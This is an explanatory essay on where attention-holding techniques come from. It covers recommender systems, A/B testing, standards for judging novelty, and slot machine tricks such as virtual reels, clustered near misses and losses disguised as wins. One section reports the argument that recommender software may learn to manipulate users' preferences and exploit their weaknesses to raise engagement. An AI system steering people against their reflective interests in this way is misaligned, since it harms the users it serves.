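# Where Attention Exploits Came From: Human Design, Older Media or Automated Optimization

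## What an attention exploit is and why its origin matters

An attention exploit is a technique that reliably holds people's attention longer than they would choose on reflection. It may be a feature of an interface, such as a feed with no last page, a way of wording a headline, or a rule for choosing what a person sees next. Most present-day examples come from apps and social media feeds, but newspapers, broadcasters and casinos used such techniques long before smartphones. Designers invented some of the techniques that apps now use, and others came from those older media. Some may have emerged from software that optimizes for clicks and viewing time, without anyone specifying the technique, but how many did is disputed.

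### Attention that people would give again

A woman opens a video app at ten in the evening to watch one recipe. A second clip starts by itself, then a third, and at a quarter past eleven she puts the phone down and wishes she had stopped after the recipe. Her neighbour spends two hours watching a film and would gladly do it again. Only the app used an attention exploit, even though the film held attention for longer, because the test is the viewer's own considered judgement of the time spent, and how long they watched matters little.

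Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) illustrate the same distinction with party food in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. A guest eats nearly a whole bowl of chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that somebody will take it away. If the bowl held salad, the guest would welcome the refill, but the host would see the same behaviour.

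Their mathematical model splits a viewer into an impulsive self and a reflective self. The impulsive self moves straight on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. The reflective self wants a certain amount and then wants to stop. Let p be the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, and q the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more. If p is zero, the viewer leaves when she has had enough, after 1/(1 − q) items on average, and longer sessions do mean happier viewers. If p is above zero, she can leave only when an item fails to hook her, so she overshoots by p/(1 − p) items on average.

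Suppose, with invented numbers, that q is 0.9, so she wants ten items. If half of all items hook her, she watches an average of 11. If nine in ten do, she watches 19, and a team that reads longer sessions as satisfaction will think it has improved the product. Suppose also that a wanted item is worth 1.5 to her and the time any item takes is worth 1. Ten wanted items leave her 5 ahead, and each unwanted one takes away 1, so the whole visit is a loss once p, the share of items that hook her, passes five-sixths. A viewer who foresees this does best to stay away, which is how the model accounts for people who quit "cold turkey" at the height of their use. Kleinberg and colleagues assume throughout that the platform is trying to make its users happy, so none of this requires bad intent.

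Studies of real phone use support the same conclusion. Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Scroll Again*, followed 21 people for a week and surveyed them about 1,445 social media sessions. The gap between the time a person had meant to spend and the time they felt they had spent predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did (coefficients of 0.76 and 0.36). In a model that included both, the coefficient for length fell to 0.18. Most participants were undergraduates, and they reported both the gap and the regret themselves, so a bad mood may have affected both answers. But a much larger study by Lukoff and others, which Ahmed and colleagues summarise, covered 86,402 sessions of app use and found that length predicted neither how meaningful nor how problematic a session felt. Whether the user had opened the app for a purpose or out of habit did predict how the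 session felt.

Researchers in human–computer interaction use a similar term, "attention capture damaging patterns". *Defining and Identifying Attention Capture Deceptive Designs in Digital Interfaces*, by Monge Roffarello, Lukoff and De Russis, reviewed 43 papers and identified eleven such patterns, from Time Fog to Infinite Scroll. According to the summary of this typology in *The Engagement-Prolonging Designs Teens Encounter on Very Large Online Platforms* (2024), the patterns exploit known psychological biases, remove the need for users to make decisions, and make people lose track of their goals and of time, which they later regret. Some patterns deceive people, for example with a fake social notification, while others tempt them with short-term satisfaction. The typology sorts patterns by how they act on people, so it leaves open where each one came from. An attention exploit also doesn't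 have to be addictive. The literature review in *A Necessary Evil* (2026) reports that researchers have found it easier to demonstrate the effects of these designs than to justify the popular language of addiction.

### How a recommender system works

Engagement is measured behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes, comments and return visits. A recommender system is software that chooses and orders what each user sees, usually by predicting engagement. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), explains how these systems work.

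1. People make a stock of items, such as posts, videos and advertisements. A fast first pass cuts the stock to a few hundred candidates for the user who has just opened the app.
2. For each candidate, the software estimates how likely this user is to engage with it, mainly by looking at how similar users engaged with similar items.
3. The software ranks the candidates by that estimate, with some adjustments, for instance to stop one prolific poster from filling the whole feed.
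4. It records what the user does, and the record feeds the next round of predictions.

YouTube's software predicts how long a person will watch, while Facebook's combines predicted likes, reactions, comments and reshares into a weighted score. These predictions are rough for any one person. Narayanan reports that users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms, and a little over 5% on TikTok. The systems compensate by collecting a lot of data on each user. Someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of more than half a million videos.

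These steps need no theory of human psychology. Social media companies have hired hundreds of psychologists, but Narayanan says they influence the design of the interface, while the ranking software mostly looks for patterns in behaviour. Engineers once put more of their own judgement into ranking. In 2010, for example, Facebook's engineers manually set how much weight a photo carried relative to text. By contrast, the feed code that X (formerly Twitter) released on January 20, 2026 replaces manual features with machine-learned predictions, according to *X exposes algorithm secrets*, an article in the advertising trade publication PPC Land.

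Recording behaviour turns the process into a loop. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes this loop as running from behaviour to data, to algorithm, to exposure and back to behaviour. Small early leads grow in such a loop. In MusicLab, an experiment that Lerman describes, people evaluated songs by unknown artists, which the researchers ranked by earlier downloads. A few songs became far more popular than the rest, a song's popularity varied widely between identical set-ups, and its quality predicted its success poorly. An item at the top of a feed may therefore be unusually good at holding attention, or it may have gained an early lead by chance.

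*Bridging Systems* (2023) notes that engagement is often an effective stand-in for what people want, though it can also reward sensational or addictive material. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) built news feeds from what young adults said they preferred and compared them with a feed that maximised engagement. The stated-preference feeds differed from the engagement feed more than a random ordering did. But people may name the news they think they ought to read, so stated preferences are also an imperfect record of what they want on reflection.

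### How an A/B test works

An A/B test is an experiment that shows different versions to randomly chosen users and compares what they do. *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) gives an example from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, where a team wanted to let advertisers add extra links to their ads. The software randomly assigned users to the old or new layout, kept them in the same group on every visit, and logged what both groups did. Because the assignment was random, the team could attribute differences between the groups to the links. The team's target was more revenue per user without harm to the main measures of engagement. The links raised revenue but slowed the page and worsened the engagement measures. When the team made room for the links by showing fewer ads, the feature still brought in tens of millions of dollars a year and left users no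 worse off.

Much depends on the metric a team targets. Kohavi and Longbotham point out that a worse search engine forces people to type more queries, so a team that aimed at market share could end up rewarding bad search. They recommend measuring repeat visits instead. Tests are also often short because, as Narayanan observes, companies can seldom wait six months for a result. A two-week test will miss a user who takes half a year to conclude that an app has done her no good.

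### Three origins, and why they blur

An attention exploit can reach an app in three ways. A designed exploit was built on purpose to hold attention. An inherited exploit came from older media such as newspapers, broadcasting or casinos. A surfaced exploit emerged from automated optimization that nobody had set up to find it.

Real cases tend to straddle these labels because every technique needs both a proposer and a selector. The proposer is the person or system that came up with the technique, and the selector is the person, market, test or algorithm that picked it from the alternatives and spread it. Kohavi and Longbotham report that only a third of the ideas that teams tested at Microsoft improved the metric they were meant to improve. A feature that survives such a test is designed, in the sense that someone built it on purpose. But its makers presumably believed in the failed ideas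 too, so their belief does little to explain why users now see this feature. Its success in the test explains that, although the test could select only from ideas that people had proposed.

YouTube's early thumbnails had origins in human design, older media and automated optimization. Before 2012 the site's software optimized for click-through rate, and Narayanan describes how clickbait thumbnails, including sexualised images, became ubiquitous. Uploaders made the pictures on purpose, the ranking software spread them, and magazines had used similar pictures to sell copies for decades.

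Either role can fall to a person or to a machine, which gives four combinations.

| Proposer | Selector | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | A television writer ends an episode on a cliffhanger, and the producer keeps it. |
| Person | Machine | Advertisers supply pictures of earwax and toenail fungus, and software that maximises clicks spreads them. |
| Machine | Person | A language model drafts twenty headlines, and an editor picks one. |
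| Machine | Machine | A program generates versions of an advertisement and steers viewers automatically towards whichever draws the most clicks. |

The earwax advertisements also show how a technique can change category, from one that an algorithm surfaced to one that people design. So few people click on online advertisements that the software registers a success if even one viewer in a thousand clicks out of morbid curiosity, and it doesn't record the others' disgust. Narayanan thinks these images almost certainly reached the public through the optimization of click rates rather than a plan to revolt people, but he adds that advertisers have since learned to exploit the effect.

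A recommender system does not fit neatly into any row of the table. People make the items, so the proposer of each post or video is human. But the software selects which of millions of items to show each person at each moment, and no human may ever have considered that pairing. Some years ago, Netflix users complained that the service seemed to match thumbnails to their race, for example by showing Black viewers two minor Black characters from a film. Netflix replied that it did not ask users about race. Narayanan explains that both could be true, because viewing history alone can be enough to reconstruct something close to a racial category.

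### What the origins have to do with automated search

The origin of attention exploits matters beyond the history of app design because some writers, including the AI researcher Stuart Russell, treat recommender systems as a demonstration that automated search finds weaknesses in people. They argue that the engineers never listed human weaknesses. The engineers specified a quantity such as clicks or watch time, the software searched for whatever raised it, and the result keeps people clicking or watching against their better judgement. They conclude that more powerful search should be expected to find more weaknesses.

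The claim has stronger and weaker versions. Russell claims that the software does best by changing users' preferences to make the users more predictable, and zachfreitasgroff (2021) looked for evidence of this in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) claims only that recommenders could have an incentive of this kind, in the technical sense that influencing users in that way would raise the system's training reward. Lerman argues that recommenders learn to trigger fast, emotional responses. People knew about all the responses she lists, including outrage, envy, status-seeking and loyalty to one's own group, long before feeds existed.

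Sceptics answer that the software sorted material that people had made, and that editors, broadcasters and casino operators already knew a great deal about how to hold an audience. Recommenders are strong evidence for the power of search only if the search found something that people had not already found. A feed that spread familiar tricks faster and more cheaply than any editor could would still matter to its users, but it would be evidence about distribution. To be evidence of discovery, the feed would have to find a way of holding attention that nobody had recorded or used. Telling which of these happened requires knowing who proposed each technique, what selected it and whether anyone had it before, as well as a standard for what counts as new.

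## How to tell a new exploit from a rediscovered one

Suppose a feed starts to favour videos that cut off just before the ending, and people watch for longer as a result. One observer says the software found a human weakness. Another replies that serial novelists ended chapters this way in the nineteenth century. They may agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the software discovered anything, because "new" can mean that nobody had used the trick before, that nobody had used it in this form, or that nobody would have expected it to work. Five questions distinguish these meanings.

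### Five questions to ask of any technique

1. Does the technique hold attention in a controlled experiment? The best evidence compares randomly chosen groups and also asks people afterwards whether they were glad of the time. Without an experiment it is easy to mistake popularity for power, as the songs in MusicLab that rose on an early lead show. Experiments can mislead as well. A team that tries forty variants, using a test that gives a false alarm one time in twenty, should expect about two apparent effects even if none of the variants does anything.

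2. Was it on record before the optimizer ran? This takes a dated document, such as a trade manual, a patent or an internal memo, that describes the technique well enough for a reader to have used it. The trouble is that the answer depends on how loosely one describes the technique. "Withholding the ending" is as old as storytelling. "Cutting a fifteen-second clip at the thirteenth second" is new, but at that level of detail so is almost everything.

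3. Who proposed it? Design documents, test logs and the memories of people who were there can all help. But company legends tend to shrink a team to one person, and ranking software often gets the credit for ideas that uploaders had. In most feeds the proposer is whoever made the video, though laboratory systems that learn to steer people's choices can try moves that no person suggested.

4. What selected it? Here one needs the list of candidates and the measure by which one of them won. Outsiders rarely see the losers, and without them a lucky survivor looks like a good idea. There may also have been several selectors in a row: an editor keeps three headlines out of twelve, a test picks one of the three, and ranking software decides who sees it.

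5. Would an informed practitioner have predicted it? Only a forecast from before the result is good evidence, since almost any result seems natural once somebody has explained it. Wrong forecasts prove less than they seem to, because experienced people often misjudge quite ordinary changes, as the failed ideas at Microsoft show.

### New in kind, in form or in fit

A new technique may be new in kind or only in form. It is new in kind if it works through a psychological mechanism that nobody had identified or used. A flicker pattern would qualify if it kept people at a screen for reasons that no known account of attention explains. A technique is new in form if it uses a known mechanism in a new format, such as ending a fifteen-second clip, rather than a chapter, on a cliffhanger.

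An exploit has novelty in fit when it matches known material to a person and a moment in a new way. For example, an app might show a clip of a baker shaping loaves to a nurse who has just finished a night shift, and she might watch similar clips for forty minutes. Bakers have been on television for decades, and people have long found repetitive handwork soothing. The new part is the discovery that this nurse would be unable to stop watching at seven in the morning.

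A recommender system easily produces new matches like this all day, but a newspaper editor could almost never produce one. This match matters to the nurse, and such matches may add up to a great deal of lost time across millions of people. But one new match is much weaker evidence that search uncovers unknown weaknesses than one new mechanism would be.

### What patent examiners look for

Under US patent law, an invention must pass two tests. No earlier source (the "prior art") may contain it, and it must not have been obvious to a person skilled in the field. A dispute over gym equipment shows why newness alone is not enough. A company held a patent on a weight plate with three openings that served as handles. Earlier patents described plates with one, two and four openings, so a plate with three was new. The court still presumed it obvious, since the earlier patents suggested that more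 grips were better, and the company could not show that three did anything unexpected. The court did not count the years in which nobody had made such a plate in the company's favour.

That case comes from USPTO's *Supporting a Rejection Under 35 U.S.C. 103* (2024), part of the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) manual for examiners. The manual also covers something very close to what an A/B test does. In a 1955 case, the applicant claimed a chemical process at 40 to 80°C with 25 to 70% acid, when the same process was already known at 100°C with 10% acid. The court held that once people know the general conditions of a process, finding the best values by routine experiment is not inventive. Applicants can get round this rule mainly by showing either that nobody had recognised that the variable affected the result, or that the new value produced a different kind of result. A larger improvement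 of the expected kind is much less persuasive, even if nobody expected it to be so large.

For attention exploits, the rule separates surprise at the size of an effect from surprise at the kind of effect. Under the same manual, USPTO examiners cannot reject an application solely because something is "common knowledge"; they have to point to evidence. Similarly, someone who dismisses a feed's methods as what editors always knew ought to be able to name an editor who used them, or at least a manual that describes them.

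### Boden on rediscovery

In *Computer Models of Creativity*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009) calls an idea P-creative ("P" for psychological) if it is new to whoever produced it, even if others had it before, and H-creative ("H" for historical) if nobody had ever had it. Her examples of P-creativity in machines include programs that drew scientific generalisations that people had first drawn centuries earlier. The concept of P-creativity separates independent rediscovery from copying, a difference that matters little in patent law because neither earns a patent.

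A rediscovered exploit can be evidence of what search can do, because software that finds a known trick without having encountered it has shown that it can find weaknesses unaided. For example, DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Yet McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the representations that formed inside its network during training.

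Feeds rarely offer such a clear case. The software ranks videos by people who grew up on television and tabloids, so a familiar trick at the top of a feed may have come from the makers. The trick counts as an independent rediscovery only if the makers didn't intend it and the software assembled it from the order or timing of items. So even when everyone agrees that a trick is old, it matters whether it came from the makers or the software.

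Boden also distinguishes three ways of producing ideas, which roughly match the grades of novelty. Combining familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways resembles novelty in fit. Exploring an accepted style without changing its rules resembles novelty in form. Transforming the rules themselves is closest to novelty in kind. The chemist Kekulé did this when he proposed that benzene was a ring, at a time when chemists thought of such molecules as strings. Boden concedes that the line between exploring and transforming is unclear, because any rule change, however trivial, allows something that was impossible before. She advises counting superficial "tweaking" as exploration and judging case by case whether a change goes deeper.

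### How researchers checked AlphaZero's ideas against human chess

AlphaZero plays chess better than any person, so it plausibly contains chess ideas that people lack. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) set out to find some of these ideas and check that they were new. Their procedure is the most demanding of the three standards and doesn't require a written description of the idea.

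They began with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher, a large gap at that level, so the disagreements pointed to ideas the program had learned late in its training. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it had rejected, and looked for a direction in the network's internal activity that separated the two. Each such direction was a candidate concept.

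The researchers next tested whether each candidate concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the finished program, trained it on positions that exemplified the concept, and tested it on positions it had not seen. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. To test for novelty, they compared how well they could reconstruct each remaining concept from 17,184 positions from human games and from the same number from AlphaZero's own games. They dropped 27.1% of the remaining concepts because the AlphaZero positions did not give a consistently better reconstruction, which left fewer than 2% of the candidates.

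Four grandmasters then tried puzzles built from the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The players' scores rose from 0 to 42%, from 33 to 58%, from 25 to 42% and from 38 to 44%. Each player faced only 12 or 16 puzzles per round, so the gains ranged from one extra puzzle to five. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's lines, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to this sort of puzzle.

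The opening round is also valuable because some of the best players in the world gave their answers before they saw the program's. Their answers help show whether an informed practitioner would have predicted the program's ideas, and mostly the players did not predict them.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero uses a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakens the black king's position, then withdraws the bishop. Schut and colleagues note that human players already used bishops this way. They consider a later queen sacrifice potentially new, and it works only because of the weakened pawns. They report that AlphaZero's concepts often combine and apply known chess ideas in ways that break with human principles. On the scale used here, that looks more like novelty in form or fit than novelty in kind, even though AlphaZero was far stronger than the players it taught and had no human games to imitate. A claim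 that a video feed found a new kind of exploit should need at least as much evidence as the same claim about AlphaZero and chess.

### Forty-one shades of blue

Google's test of link colours is a small but unusually well documented case. Douglas Bowman, who had joined Google as its first visual designer, left in March 2009 and explained why in *Goodbye, Google* (2009), a post on his blog, Stopdesign. He wrote that a team that could not decide between two blues was testing 41 shades between them, and that he had recently had to prove his case on whether a border should be 3, 4 or 5 pixels wide.

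Dan Cobley, the managing director of Google UK, later said that a slightly purpler blue drew more clicks than a slightly greener one, and that choosing it brought in an extra $200 million a year in advertising revenue (quoted in the Christian Science Monitor's *Google tests turning search results from blue to black*).

Google ran a controlled experiment and, by its own account, found an effect. But it counted clicks, and neither Bowman nor Cobley reported whether anybody stayed longer than they wished to. The evidence therefore supports a claim about clicking but doesn't show an attention exploit. The revenue figure is also a poor guide to how strongly the colour affected people. Cobley himself attributed the sum to the scale of the business, which makes even a tiny change in behaviour worth a lot of money.

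One test is whether the technique was already on record, and blue links were. In Mozilla's *Why are hyperlinks blue?*, a designer who has made websites since 2001 recalls always using blue and arguing for a specific shade of it. So designers knew that link colour mattered, but there is no sign that any of them had recorded this particular purplish blue as the best.

People proposed the shades that Google tested. *Marissa Mayer*, Paul Curzon's profile of the Google executive who championed the test, starts the story with a designer's suggestion. The team chose the two end points, and filling in the shades between them was mechanical. Clicks determined which shade won. Google often ran experiments on designs and used the results to drive its decisions, according to Irene Au, its director of user experience, in TechRadar's *The secrets of Google's design team*. People still had to decide to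 judge the shades by clicks and to put the winner live.

The remaining question is whether the result was predictable. Under the patent rule it was, because designers already knew that colour mattered, the candidates were few and obvious, and the winner produced more clicks, which was what everyone was looking for. The team could not say which blue would win, but that left only a position on a scale unpredicted. Calling the result a discovery for that reason would be too crude, since a team that could predict the winner would not need a test.

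The purpler blue was a new setting, but it reached none of the three grades. It revealed no new mechanism, since links worked as they had before. Google was also looking for one shade for everybody, so there was no new match to a person or a moment. If the software had learned to give each user a different blue at different hours, the result would have been new in fit. If one shade had caused people to reread the same page for an hour, a court might well have called that a difference in kind.

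Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Tests Light Blue Links Again To Match Mobile Link Color* (2018) reported that Google was testing a lighter blue again, after several earlier trials. GoodUI, which collects test results, reported in *Google Has Been A/B Testing Link Colors (Again)* that Google turned down a lighter blue in 2019. The post's author then ran the colours through a contrast checker and suggested that the paler links lost because they stood out less. This explanation is plausible, and it would mean the result fits what designers already knew, but it would be more convincing if someone had written it down before the test.

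### What the records leave out

Nobody can search everything that newspaper editors, showmen and casino managers ever tried. They never wrote much of it down, and companies keep most of their test results private. GoodUI's author could see that Google had rejected the lighter blue, but not how large the effect was. "New" can therefore only mean "no earlier example found so far", and a single old memo can overturn the claim. Boden likewise calls Shakespeare's image of sleep as a knitter mending a torn sleeve historically new, on the assumption that he did not borrow it from an earlier writer such as Petrarch.

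Gaps in the historical record make techniques look newer than they are, which favours the claim that automated optimization discovered them. Loose descriptions make techniques look older, because they match more precedents. The practical remedy is to say which sources one has checked. Failing to find a headline trick in a century of digitised newspapers is some evidence that it is new, but failing to find a fairground barker's sense of timing in any archive is very weak evidence, since archives rarely record timing.

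Exploits that people cannot put into words are even harder to classify as new or rediscovered. A market trader may hold a crowd with a rhythm of pauses that he could never explain. A search for written precedents would miss it, so software that found the same rhythm would get credit for inventing it. A recommender system may rely on a pattern across thousands of viewing histories that nobody can describe, in which case nobody knows what precedent to look for. Some researchers now use software to generate hypotheses about why one headline outperforms another. This may put a few such patterns into words, though a fluent explanation can be wrong.

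Schut and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing chess positions with each other and by teaching through puzzles. Researchers could try something similar with feeds by showing experienced editors a few hundred of a feed's successful sequences, without explanation, and then asking them to pick the winner from new pairs. Editors who improved would have learned the pattern, whether or not they could name it, while those who picked well from the start would have known it already. If the editors neither knew the pattern nor learned it, the sequences might rely on something they couldn't grasp, or might have succeeded by luck. Researchers would need a fresh randomised test on new viewers to find out which.

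## Slot machines: design refined by measurement

Editors and showmen wrote down little of what they knew about holding a crowd, but slot machine makers had to explain their methods to patent examiners and to Nevada's gambling regulators, who kept transcripts of their hearings. The makers' techniques are therefore fairly easy to trace, and people had worked out several of them long before apps ranked feeds.

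### Rewards at unpredictable intervals

A slot machine player pays to spin a row of reels and wins if certain symbols stop on the payline, a line across the middle of the window. The psychologist B. F. Skinner discussed these machines in *Science and Human Behavior* (1953). According to Harrigan's *Slot Machines* (2007), Skinner suggested that they pay out often enough to keep the gambler playing but seldom enough for the house to make money.

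Skinner studied how the pattern of rewards, which he called a schedule of reinforcement, affects behaviour. On a fixed-ratio schedule, the reward comes after a set number of actions, such as five lever presses. On a variable-ratio schedule, it comes after an unpredictable number. Slot machines use a variable-ratio schedule, or strictly a close relative of one, because every spin has the same chance of winning regardless of earlier results.

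People and animals tend to keep trying for a long time after unpredictable rewards stop, likely in part because the change is hard to detect. If a lever has paid every time, a single failure is a clear sign that something has changed. If it pays one time in five at random, ten failures in a row will happen by luck about 11% of the time, so a player who has just lost ten times has little reason to think it has stopped paying.

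Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019), in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, set up a game of this kind for psychology students. Each play cost 5 cents, and one play in five won 40 cents. After 300 plays the wins stopped without warning. Many students played more than 100 more times, losing earnings they could have taken home. The experiment had no comparison group with regular payouts, so it can't show how much of this persistence came from the payout schedule, but the result fits a long line of earlier work.

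### Sixty-four stops on a reel of 22

A mechanical machine could offer only the odds its reels produced. Three reels with 22 stops each have 22 × 22 × 22 = 10,648 combinations. With one jackpot symbol on each reel, the jackpot comes up once in 10,648 spins on average. A casino that wanted to advertise a bigger prize needed longer odds, which meant bigger reels or more of them.

Inge Telnaes, an inventor in Reno, saw a commercial problem with larger slot machines. Telnaes (1984) explained in his patent, *Electronic gaming device utilizing a random number generator*, that players thought these machines gave them worse chances, and that this impression could matter more to them than published odds. His solution was to let a computer choose the result and use the reels only to display it. The computer holds a list of numbers, called a virtual reel, that is longer than the list of stops on the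 physical reel. The designer assigns each number to a stop, and a stop can have one number or several. The computer draws a number at random and halts the reel at its assigned stop.

If each virtual reel has 64 numbers and only one leads to the jackpot symbol, the chance of a jackpot on three reels is 1 in 64 × 64 × 64, or 1 in 262,144. The player still sees reels with 22 stops, which make the chance look like 1 in 10,648, so the jackpot is about 25 times rarer than it appears. Telnaes openly said he wanted a machine that players "perceived to present greater chances of payoff than it actually has", within the law.

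Harrigan found that games often had long jackpot odds without the enormous prizes those odds could fund. In four games whose jackpots he could check, the top prize for a one-coin bet was 1,000 credits or less, and the odds of winning it ranged from 1 in 46,656 to 1 in 262,144. A 1,000-credit jackpot returns 9.4% of all the money bet at odds of 1 in 10,648, but 0.4% at 1 in 262,144. The designer can put the difference into smaller, more frequent wins or leave it with the casino.

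In 1983, Nevada's Gaming Control Board considered whether to allow virtual reels. The casino company Elsinore had been running 44 nickel machines, with 88 virtual stops on each reel, at the Four Queens in Las Vegas for almost three months. Its president, Bob Maxey, argued that they made a $2,500 jackpot possible for somebody playing nickels. Colin Foster, from the rival firm Casino Electronics, told the board that he had steered his mother-in-law towards one of these machines because, after looking at the reels, he concluded that the casino couldn't afford such a prize and assumed it had made a mistake. The large manufacturer Bally warned in a letter that the machines would visually mislead players, and its president added that Bally would make them too if the board approved the idea and the market wanted it. The board voted unanimously to approve virtual reels.

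### Near misses made from blanks

A near miss is a losing outcome that looks almost like a win. At the 1983 hearing, Ray Pike, a lawyer for the manufacturer IGT, pointed out that virtual reels would let designers show jackpot symbols just above or below the payline far more often than on it. He called these "phantom" symbols false advertising, but said IGT would certainly want to offer them if the board allowed it, because they were a competitive advantage.

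Manufacturers adopted a method called clustering. About half the stops on a typical reel are blank, and each jackpot symbol sits between two blanks. When one of those blanks stops on the payline, the jackpot symbol appears directly above or below it. Giving those two blanks many of the virtual reel's numbers produces many near misses. For one reel that Harrigan analysed, the virtual reel had 72 numbers, of which the top symbol had one and the blanks on either side had five each.

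The table compares an ordinary 22-stop reel with a machine on which all three reels follow that clustered design.

| What the player sees | Plain reels, 22 stops | Clustered reels, 72 virtual stops |
|---|---|---|
| Jackpot symbol on the payline, one reel | 1 in 22 | 1 in 72 |
| Jackpot symbol just above or below it, one reel | 2 in 22 | 10 in 72 |
| Jackpot symbol somewhere in the window on all three reels | 1 in 394 | 1 in 280 |
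| Jackpot | 1 in 10,648 | 1 in 373,248 |

The clustered machine's jackpot is 35 times rarer than the plain machine's, but anyone judging by how often three jackpot symbols came into view would think the clustered machine slightly more generous.

The regulators' ruling of 1988–89 concerned a more direct method, used in machines from Universal, a Japanese-owned company. The software first determined whether a spin had won. If it had lost, the software selected a losing picture from a table, and many of those pictures showed jackpot symbols on the payline itself. The Nevada Gaming Commission voted 4 to 1 against the machines and gave Universal until the end of 1989 to alter them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Misleading Slot Machines Retrofitted, Nevada Says*. The machines made up nearly 10% of the state's 122,000 slot machines. An earlier item in the same newspaper, *A Tokyo-based slot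 machine distributor is under* (1988), had reported that the false jackpots appeared on lines the player had not paid for. Harrigan, who worked from the transcripts, agrees with the later report.

Pike, who was also at this hearing, now defended "subliminal inducements" above and below the payline, arguing that IGT had never "toyed with" the payline itself. Universal's lawyer, Frank Schreck, replied: "Whether you are two or three months pregnant, you are pregnant." One commissioner said nearly every machine in every Nevada casino contained near misses of some sort, and hoped nobody would tinker with that. The state then banned any "variable secondary decision" that changes the displayed result. Harrigan found that the rules in force in 2006 did not mention virtual reels or clustering.

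Other places had different rules. Standards for Australia and New Zealand prohibited displays that improperly suggest a near miss. A 2007 draft for Ontario would have allowed a jackpot symbol to appear next to the payline up to 12 times as often, on average, as on it. The clustered reel in the table has a ratio of ten to one, so it would have met that limit.

### Losses disguised as wins

Video slot machines let players bet on many lines at once. This made a new kind of outcome common, in which the machine pays back less than the player bet but still plays the sounds and animations of a win. Researchers call this a loss disguised as a win. *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play* (Dixon, Stange and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a player who bets 1 cent on each of 20 lines and gets 15 cents back, a net loss of 5 cents.

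The experiment compared two purpose-built games that each cost 20 cents a spin and returned 92.4% of the money bet. In 250 spins, the one-line game produced 237 silent losses and 13 wins. The 20-line game produced 168 silent losses, 33 real wins and 49 disguised losses. The player lost about $3.80 on each game, but the one-line game signalled a win 13 times and the 20-line game 82 times. Real wins in the 20-line game were smaller, averaging $1.23 against $3.55 in the one-line game.

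The researchers recruited regular players in the lobby of an Ontario casino and analysed results from 136 of them. A sensor under the spin button measured how hard each person pressed it, as a sign of arousal. Players pressed harder after disguised losses than after ordinary losses, and about as hard as after small wins. Three-quarters of the players (103) preferred the 20-line game. It's hard to attribute this preference to disguised losses alone, since the 20-line game also had more real wins.

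Sound helps disguise losses as wins. In *The Impact of Sound in Modern Multiline Video Slot Machine Play* (2013), Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues had 96 gamblers play 200 spins with sound and 200 without. Each block contained 28 real wins and 28 disguised losses. When asked how often they had won more than they bet, players guessed 36 times for the block with sound and 33 for the silent one. With the sound on, their skin conductance (a measure of sweating that tracks arousal) rose more after each outcome, and 66 of the 91 who stated a preference chose the block with sound. Heart rate changes and reported absorption did not differ between the blocks. Players overestimated their wins even in silence, perhaps because the screen still presented the disguised losses as wins.

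Both experiments show that people like these features and misremember their results. Because both fixed the number of spins, neither could show that a feature made people stay longer.

The 2017 experiment did measure absorption, using statements such as "I lost track of time". Players with more gambling problems reported more absorption in both games, with a correlation of 0.57 in the 20-line game and 0.49 in the one-line game. Absorption also rose with symptoms of depression. Dixon and colleagues call the state "dark flow" and suspect that some people gamble to escape unhappy thoughts. These correlations don't show whether the machines attract troubled people or make their problems worse.

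### Time on device

The gambling industry measures how long a player stays at a machine, which it calls time on device. This time matters because the casino earns a little from every spin. On the 20-cent game above, the average loss per spin is about 1.5 cents. A player who spins every 3.5 seconds makes more than 1,000 spins an hour and loses about $16. Doubling the time at the machine doubles the loss, even though the odds stay the same.

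The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll studied the slot machine industry and its players for *Addiction by Design* (2012). Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, an anonymous reader's account of her book, reports that games became three to four times faster when buttons and video screens replaced levers and physical reels. Bally aimed for 3.5 seconds a game. At that speed, a jackpot with odds of 1 in 262,144 takes an average of 255 hours of uninterrupted play to hit.

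Schüll found that many heavy players wanted to reach what they called the "zone", a state in which they were aware only of the game, more than they wanted to win a jackpot. Some disliked winning because it broke their rhythm. Others jammed something into the button so that the machine would play by itself. A woman named Sharon spent four days in a casino trying to lose all her money, went home to sleep, found three nickels in her bedroom and drove back to lose those too. Stories like hers come from people with serious gambling problems, so they are weak evidence about the typical visitor. But they suggest that the heaviest players may not keep playing for excitement, which is what the laboratory studies mostly measured.

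Casinos also replaced coins with player cards. Cards speed up play and let the casino follow a customer through a whole session. Gamblers spend more with them because the money feels less real. *State v. GNLV Corp* (1992), a Nevada court opinion in a tax dispute, describes an early loyalty scheme. The Golden Nugget's "24 Karat Club" rewarded members for how much they played, giving them a 50-cent ticket for every $75 they put through certain machines, whether they had won or lost.

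The same data can help protect gamblers. Some casinos have used loyalty cards to identify people in trouble and send a counsellor over, and others have offered cards that let players set their own spending limits. A game designer in Schüll's book called such measures "seatbelts that you can refuse to wear". The trade magazine Casino Enterprise Management argued in 2007 that regulators should no more dictate the look of a game than the colour of a casino's carpet, but that they should prevent outright deception.

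### What the makers reasoned, tested and kept

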